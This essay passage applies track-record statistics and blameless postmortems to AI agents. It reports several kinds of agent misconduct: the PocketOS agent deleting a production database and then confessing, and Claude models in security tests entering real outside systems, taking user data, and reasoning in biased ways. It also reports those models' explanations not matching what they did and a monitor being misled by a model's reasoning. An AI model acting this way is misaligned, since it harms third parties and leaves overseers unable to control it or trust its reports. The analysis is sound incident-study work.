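Suppose an agent has made 300 changes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only failure rates above about 1%.

For longer records, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at roughly 3 ÷ n after n changes without a failure. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

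| Changes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 1,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

At 1,000 changes a day, the last row takes three years. An agent that makes ten times as many changes would take just as long, because its failure rate per change must be ten times lower for it to fail only once a year. A team needs three years without a disaster to rule out more than one a year from the record alone.

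These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Good tests or a proof can also justify more trust than the record does alone. But a short record is weak evidence. Anderson reports that Hive's agents merged more than 20 changes in their first week with no production incidents, and takes this as validation that the project's safeguards are sufficient. Twenty clean merges rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and Anderson concedes that one week is too short to draw conclusions about long-term behaviour.

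Medical researchers face the same problem with drugs that seem to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A team whose agent has a spotless record should ask the same questions about its own monitoring.

### When the record no longer applies

The calculation assumes that future changes resemble past ones. Three hundred corrections to documentation are little evidence of how an agent will alter a database. One agent's record also can't be assumed to hold for another. KubeStellar's acceptance rate was 86% overall but 37% for requests from GitHub Copilot.

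An update can change how a familiar agent behaves, as users of Claude Code found when changes to its settings and instructions made its work worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore separates whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. Sound test results from a calm market don't justify giving a trading agent the same freedom during a crash. Its limits should then shrink, even though the agent hasn't changed.

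A reduction in an agent's autonomy also has to apply to actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. In Shajari's example, the agent's limit falls after a trading order has been approved and queued. The program that executes orders then rejects the order because its approval has an outdated version number. The design has so far been tested only with simulated trades.

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) give each released version of an agent its own grade, from zero to seven stripes. Any grade above two requires evidence from actual runs. They assessed 30 public agents from code and documentation alone. Of these, 17 received one stripe, one received two, and they could not settle the grade of the other 12. When the judges saw a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 grades stayed the same, so such grades are still too unstable to use for deciding what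 an agent may do.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues had 15 models attempt each task five times. They found that agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The study's newest models, such as GPT-5.5, are older than the best ones available now.

### Disasters that an average hides

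Counting all failures equally causes a different problem. Google compares a contacts program that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both may produce the same number of errors, but the second can destroy users' trust, and Google would consider shutting the service down while it investigated. An error budget measured in minutes of downtime would count that shutdown but not the leak.

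Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021) argues that error budgets do not reduce the risk of large incidents. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If that ratio were fixed, preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. Later research contradicts this. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig went six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in 2010, and one study found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths.

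This criticism is a little too strong, since some small failures share a cause with large ones, and a freeze gives engineers time to find it. But it applies fully to promotion, because an agent may handle thousands of small repairs well without ever encountering the situation in which it would delete a database.

### Limits that do not depend on the record

One answer is to keep separate budgets for different degrees of harm. *Agent Evals Need Incident Budgets, Not Just Accuracy* (2026) proposes a tight budget for wrong actions that a team can reverse, a looser one for tasks that fail safely, and an effectively zero budget for irreversible or external actions without proper authorisation. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. However, a budget of zero triggers a freeze only after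 the first disaster, so the team has to prevent that one by withholding the agent's permission to take the action.

A new trial after each update keeps the agent's track record current, but it takes time. If a supplier updates the model every two months and the team waits 30 days to see whether the agent's changes hold up, the agent spends half its time on trial. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording and checking agents' work, would rerun earlier tasks and automatically demote an agent whose results got worse. Rerunning tasks is much quicker, but it can reveal only problems that those tasks trigger. The team can use it to catch obvious declines while the longer trial continues.

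For the most dangerous actions, the limit on an agent's autonomy should depend on the worst possible outcome. *The Agentic Company OS* requires human approval for legal commitments and large refunds regardless of the agent's track record, and Malik's system blocks any repair that could affect too much of the network.

The online shop can work out where such limits belong. Suppose its agent has issued 300 correct refunds, so its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If no refund can exceed $50, then 1,000 refunds a day would lose at most $500 a day on average, which the shop might accept. Now suppose the agent is also allowed to delete the order database, and losing it would cost $2 million. The refunds are not evidence of how reliably the agent handles deletions, but even if the same 1% limit applied, one deletion command a day could lose an average of $20,000 a day. The shop would need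 3,000 faultless deletions to bring that down to $2,000, whereas a backup that the agent cannot reach would reduce the loss immediately.

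## Blameless postmortems

Spending caps, protected backups and similar limits usually exist because something once went wrong without them. Software teams learn which limits they need through postmortems, their written analyses of incidents. Blameless postmortems depend on people describing their own mistakes honestly. If an agent made the mistake, the team has to decide how far to trust the agent's account.

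### From air safety to Etsy and Google

The psychologist James Reason developed the idea of a "just culture" in a 1997 book on accidents in organisations, and David Marx extended it to healthcare (Geraghty, *Just Culture*). The version that most influenced software engineers came from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners. In *Just Culture*, an article on the runway collision that killed 118 people at Milan's Linate airport, Dekker (2004) rejected the comfortable belief that accidents happen because "a few people do stupid things".

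A just culture is meant to let an organisation learn from mistakes while still holding people accountable, and most versions draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Dekker (2008) objected in *Just culture* that guilt is not a fixed property of an act. People can describe the same act as a crime, a gap in training or a failure of the organisation, and each description leads to a different remedy. Dekker therefore thought that who draws the line matters more than where it is.

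John Allspaw, by then at Etsy, applied these ideas to software in a 2012 essay, which he reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. After an outage, Etsy asked the engineers involved to describe, without fear of punishment, what they had done and when, what they had seen, and what they had expected and assumed.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, turned the idea into a procedure. Teams decide in advance which incidents require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or any outage that monitoring missed. Whoever writes the postmortem must assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. Senior engineers then review the draft, because an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed".

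### The argument for dropping blame

Allspaw's argument has four steps:

1. People act reasonably, given what they know at the time. An action must have made sense to the engineer, or she would not have taken it.
2. People who expect punishment leave out details that might count against them.
3. Without those details, nobody finds the conditions that led to the failure, so it happens again, perhaps to another engineer.
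4. A company should therefore give up punishment but keep the duty to explain.

Suppose an engineer at the online shop deletes a table of customer addresses because the windows for the test and production databases look identical. If she expects to lose her job, she may report only that the table disappeared, and the shop will restore it without learning that the windows need to change. If she can speak freely about the mix-up, the shop can make the production window bright red so that the two are easier to tell apart.

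An engineer in a blameless postmortem is still accountable for what she did. Dekker's *Just Culture* distinguishes holding people accountable by punishing them from asking them to explain what happened. Etsy's engineers explained their errors and then helped design the repairs, since they knew the most about those errors. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, some also emailed their colleagues to explain a mistake so that others could avoid it. At Google, an engineer told an audience of thousands how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The audience applauded him because he had reversed the release immediately.

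### Objections to the practice

The first step of the argument, that people's actions make sense to them, is almost impossible to disprove, because even sabotage makes sense to the saboteur. It is more useful as an instruction to investigators to keep looking for reasons than as a claim about people.

Teams also find blamelessness hard to practise. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* explains that people naturally react to unexpected failures in ways that distort their understanding of the cause. Some teams may overcorrect and avoid mentioning mistakes at all. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* advises against this, since a team has to discuss a mistake to find out what caused it.

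Another objection is that Allspaw's Etsy essay is about engineers and managers and has little about the people a failure harms. Dekker (2024) starts with those people, asking who is hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. In *Reckoning With the Harm We Do*, a decade after Allspaw's essay, DeVita (2023) looked for a version of this approach for software.

The evidence that blameless postmortems work is mostly testimony. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages but gives no figures and no comparison with a company that punished people. The claim that fear makes people hide things is plausible without such a study, but it is the part of the argument that applies least to agents.

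### The PocketOS agent's confession

After an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked it why. He published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking or reading the documentation, that the deletion would affect only the staging system. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Landymore put another line of the reply directly under the headline of *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*.

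An engineer's written admission of fault is fairly convincing because she might lose her job over it. An agent has nothing to lose by admitting fault, so its frankness is no evidence that its explanation is correct.

Other records can confirm some of the confession. The agent did send the command, and Crane writes that the rules it quoted match the ones it was working under. But Crane's post does not include the agent's reasoning before the deletion, so readers can't tell whether it "guessed". The agent may have reported that reasoning accurately, or it may have written a plausible explanation based on the record of its actions.

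Even an accurate confession would not have helped much. Allspaw distinguishes a "first story", about what people should have done, from a "second story", about the system weaknesses that made the failure possible. The confession is a first story and omits two weaknesses that Crane himself describes, a token that could delete anything and backups stored with the data.

Agents will usually explain their actions at length when asked, so the main difficulty for a team is knowing whether an explanation matches what drove the action.

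### Four break-ins during security tests

Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

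| Model | What it did | How it described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's leaked login details to enter its database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
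| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside system and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

The last model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up on the task. The command for giving up failed because of a second configuration error, and the model tried it seven more times during the run.

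These setup faults suit an ordinary blameless postmortem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth incident, took this approach. Anthropic wrote that it would treat the fixes as its own responsibility, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as it should. The models had false information and had, "arguably reasonably", believed that the real systems were simulations, which is the first step of Allspaw's argument applied to a model.

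In September Anthropic changed its diagnosis. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now found two faults in the models' conduct. One was biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

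### Whether the explanations matched the actions

During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the computer outputs it had seen, one at a time, and asked whether they came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the original model had clearly treated new evidence this way in only 1% of its actions. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the question draws attention to something a model working on a task might ignore.

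A second experiment is more convincing. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 many times from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before, so its stated belief had little influence on what it did.

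Stronger evidence changed Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

The models' answers also depended on how they were questioned. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to enter the real company's system, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not. The PocketOS agent may likewise have conceded its faults because the question was leading.

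Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read, up from 13% otherwise. Anthropic describes the effect as small, but it faintly resembles an engineer leaving things out of a report to her manager. An agent can behave this way without fearing dismissal, because training can also reward some answers over others. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 was far more honest when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. A developer that penalised models for admitting mistakes might similarly teach them to stop.

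Tools that read a model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 carried a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic does not treat the result as decisive.

### What a transcript adds to a witness

An engineer can describe an incident only from memory, which fades and changes as she discusses it. An agent's transcript can preserve every command and result, along with the reasoning the agent wrote down at the time. Investigators can also change one line at any point in the transcript and rerun the model from there.

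This changed how Anthropic understood the internal research model, which had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In July Anthropic called this a notable difference from the older models and counted it among its reasons for cautious optimism. In September it reran the model from that point, for up to ten more actions each time, and the model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of the runs. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions tend to repeat, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

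Reruns are limited because Anthropic had to simulate how outside systems would respond and used language models to classify most of the results. They also need a complete, unaltered record. In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. This makes the transcripts more useful, but it does not guarantee that the models' explanations in them are accurate. The finding does not cover a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, which Anthropic had not yet assessed.

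A complete record helps only if somebody reads it. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that Anthropic later came across while compiling material for METR, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The facts had been in the company's files all along, but the third step of Allspaw's argument still applies, because a failure nobody has read about can recur just as a hidden one can.

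An agent's explanation can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An investigator should therefore establish what an agent did before reading the agent's explanation.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browser history. A company that uses agents should save these records itself, along with the exact instructions, permissions and model version, because it may be unable to rerun the incident once its supplier has retired the model.

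### Who learns from an incident

Google spreads lessons among its staff through a postmortem of the month, reading clubs and a game called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which new engineers re-enact a past incident. This takes time, and the lessons have to be taught again as staff change.

An agent may keep no memory of an incident once its session ends. Even if PocketOS had received a perceptive confession from its agent, a new session the next morning could have started with an agent that knew nothing about it. But if a company changes a test, a permission or an instruction, the change applies to every copy of the agent from then on, which is faster and more complete than any training course for engineers. A bad change spreads just as quickly, as it did when Anthropic told Claude Code to write less.

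Anthropic rebuilt its incidents as simulations and made them a standard part of its automatic testing before release. One was a security exercise that no model could solve within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs of this exercise, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run the model believed, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way, so these rates may not predict behaviour on real systems. Anthropic also added monitors that automatically halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

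It then tested its safeguards on the original transcripts. The new monitors caught the behaviour reliably. An existing safeguard in Claude Code, which checks actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Any team that keeps transcripts can similarly test whether a new rule would have stopped the incident that prompted it.

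The reruns also show that written instructions are a weak way to restrict an agent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it, immediately before its next action, which systems were in scope. It stopped only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. A permission, by contrast, applies no matter how many turns have passed. Crane drew the same conclusion from his own loss, writing that system prompts, which contain an agent's standing instructions, are "advisory, not enforcing".

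Suppose the online shop writes five postmortems a month and each takes 20 hours of staff time. If agents cause ten times as many incidents, the postmortems will take 1,000 hours a month, or the work of about six people. The shop could instead write one for each new kind of failure and handle repeats with automatic rules.

Rules accumulate, though, like feature flags. If the shop has 100 rules and each wrongly blocks a different 0.1% of the agent's actions, together they wrongly block 10%. Recording which incident led to each rule makes it easier to decide whether the rule is still needed.

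### Whom a finding protects

Blameless postmortems are meant to stop companies from closing an investigation with "human error" and leaving a bad tool in place. Companies can make the same finding when the tool is an agent, as Amazon did when it attributed the Kiro outage to user error.

"The AI did it" can protect an organisation in the same way. Crane used the confession as evidence against Cursor, which made the coding tool, and Railway, which hosted the data. He had good reason to complain. For example, Railway had not warned him that a token created to manage web addresses could also delete production data. But PocketOS had left that token in a file the agent could read, and its latest recoverable backup at the time was three months old. Crane blames the suppliers for both.

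Dekker's questions about harm are useful in the PocketOS case. Car rental companies that relied on PocketOS had no record of bookings for customers who arrived on Saturday morning. An agent can't compensate those companies or help them rebuild their records. That obligation falls on PocketOS and perhaps its suppliers, however the agent behaved.

In its July diagnosis, Anthropic focused on the test setup and did not blame the models. This was partly right, since Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. But focusing on the setup made it easier to accept the models' own explanation of their conduct.

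Either a token with narrower permissions or an agent that stopped to ask would have been enough to save PocketOS's database. The postmortem should therefore cover both the token's broad permissions and the agent's failure to ask, and name someone responsible for each repair.

### When the fault is in the agent's dispositions

One reason Google gives for not focusing on individuals in a postmortem is that "You can't 'fix' people", but a company can fix its systems and processes. A model differs from a person here because its maker can retrain it. If investigators ignored Mythos 5's recklessness out of habit, they would leave in place a fault that Anthropic may be able to repair.

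The repair also depends on why the model acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

*Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* explains that retributive just cultures treat recklessness and negligence as unacceptable, so people found to have been reckless can no longer count on protection. Investigators don't need to decide whether Mythos 5 deserves punishment, so they can use "reckless" simply to describe its behaviour and look for the cause.

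Anthropic found no single root cause, but it found a training decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The second did not practise on these tasks, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

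In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a copy from midway through the process with a broader set of such tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake "stemming from imperfect information".

This finding doesn't blame the people who trained the model. It explains what they knew, why the choice made sense to them and what they have since learned. A postmortem can therefore address a fault in an agent's dispositions if it treats the agent as part of the system. Investigators can describe the agent's faults as bluntly as they would a broken valve, while still assuming that the people who built, trained and deployed it acted in good faith.

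A customer can do only part of a blameless postmortem on an AI agent. PocketOS could not examine how Anthropic had trained Claude or change the resulting model. It had to assume in its own postmortem that another agent might do the same thing, so permissions and backups were more useful to examine.

The maker can examine the training, but it is judging its own product, so Dekker's question about who draws the line applies here too. METR wants independent investigators to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. According to The Decoder, METR says the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and will allow its employees to share confidential information. Those employees are in a similar position to Etsy's engineers in 2012. They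 may know which training choices seemed doubtful at the time, and they are more likely to tell METR if doing so doesn't put their jobs at risk.
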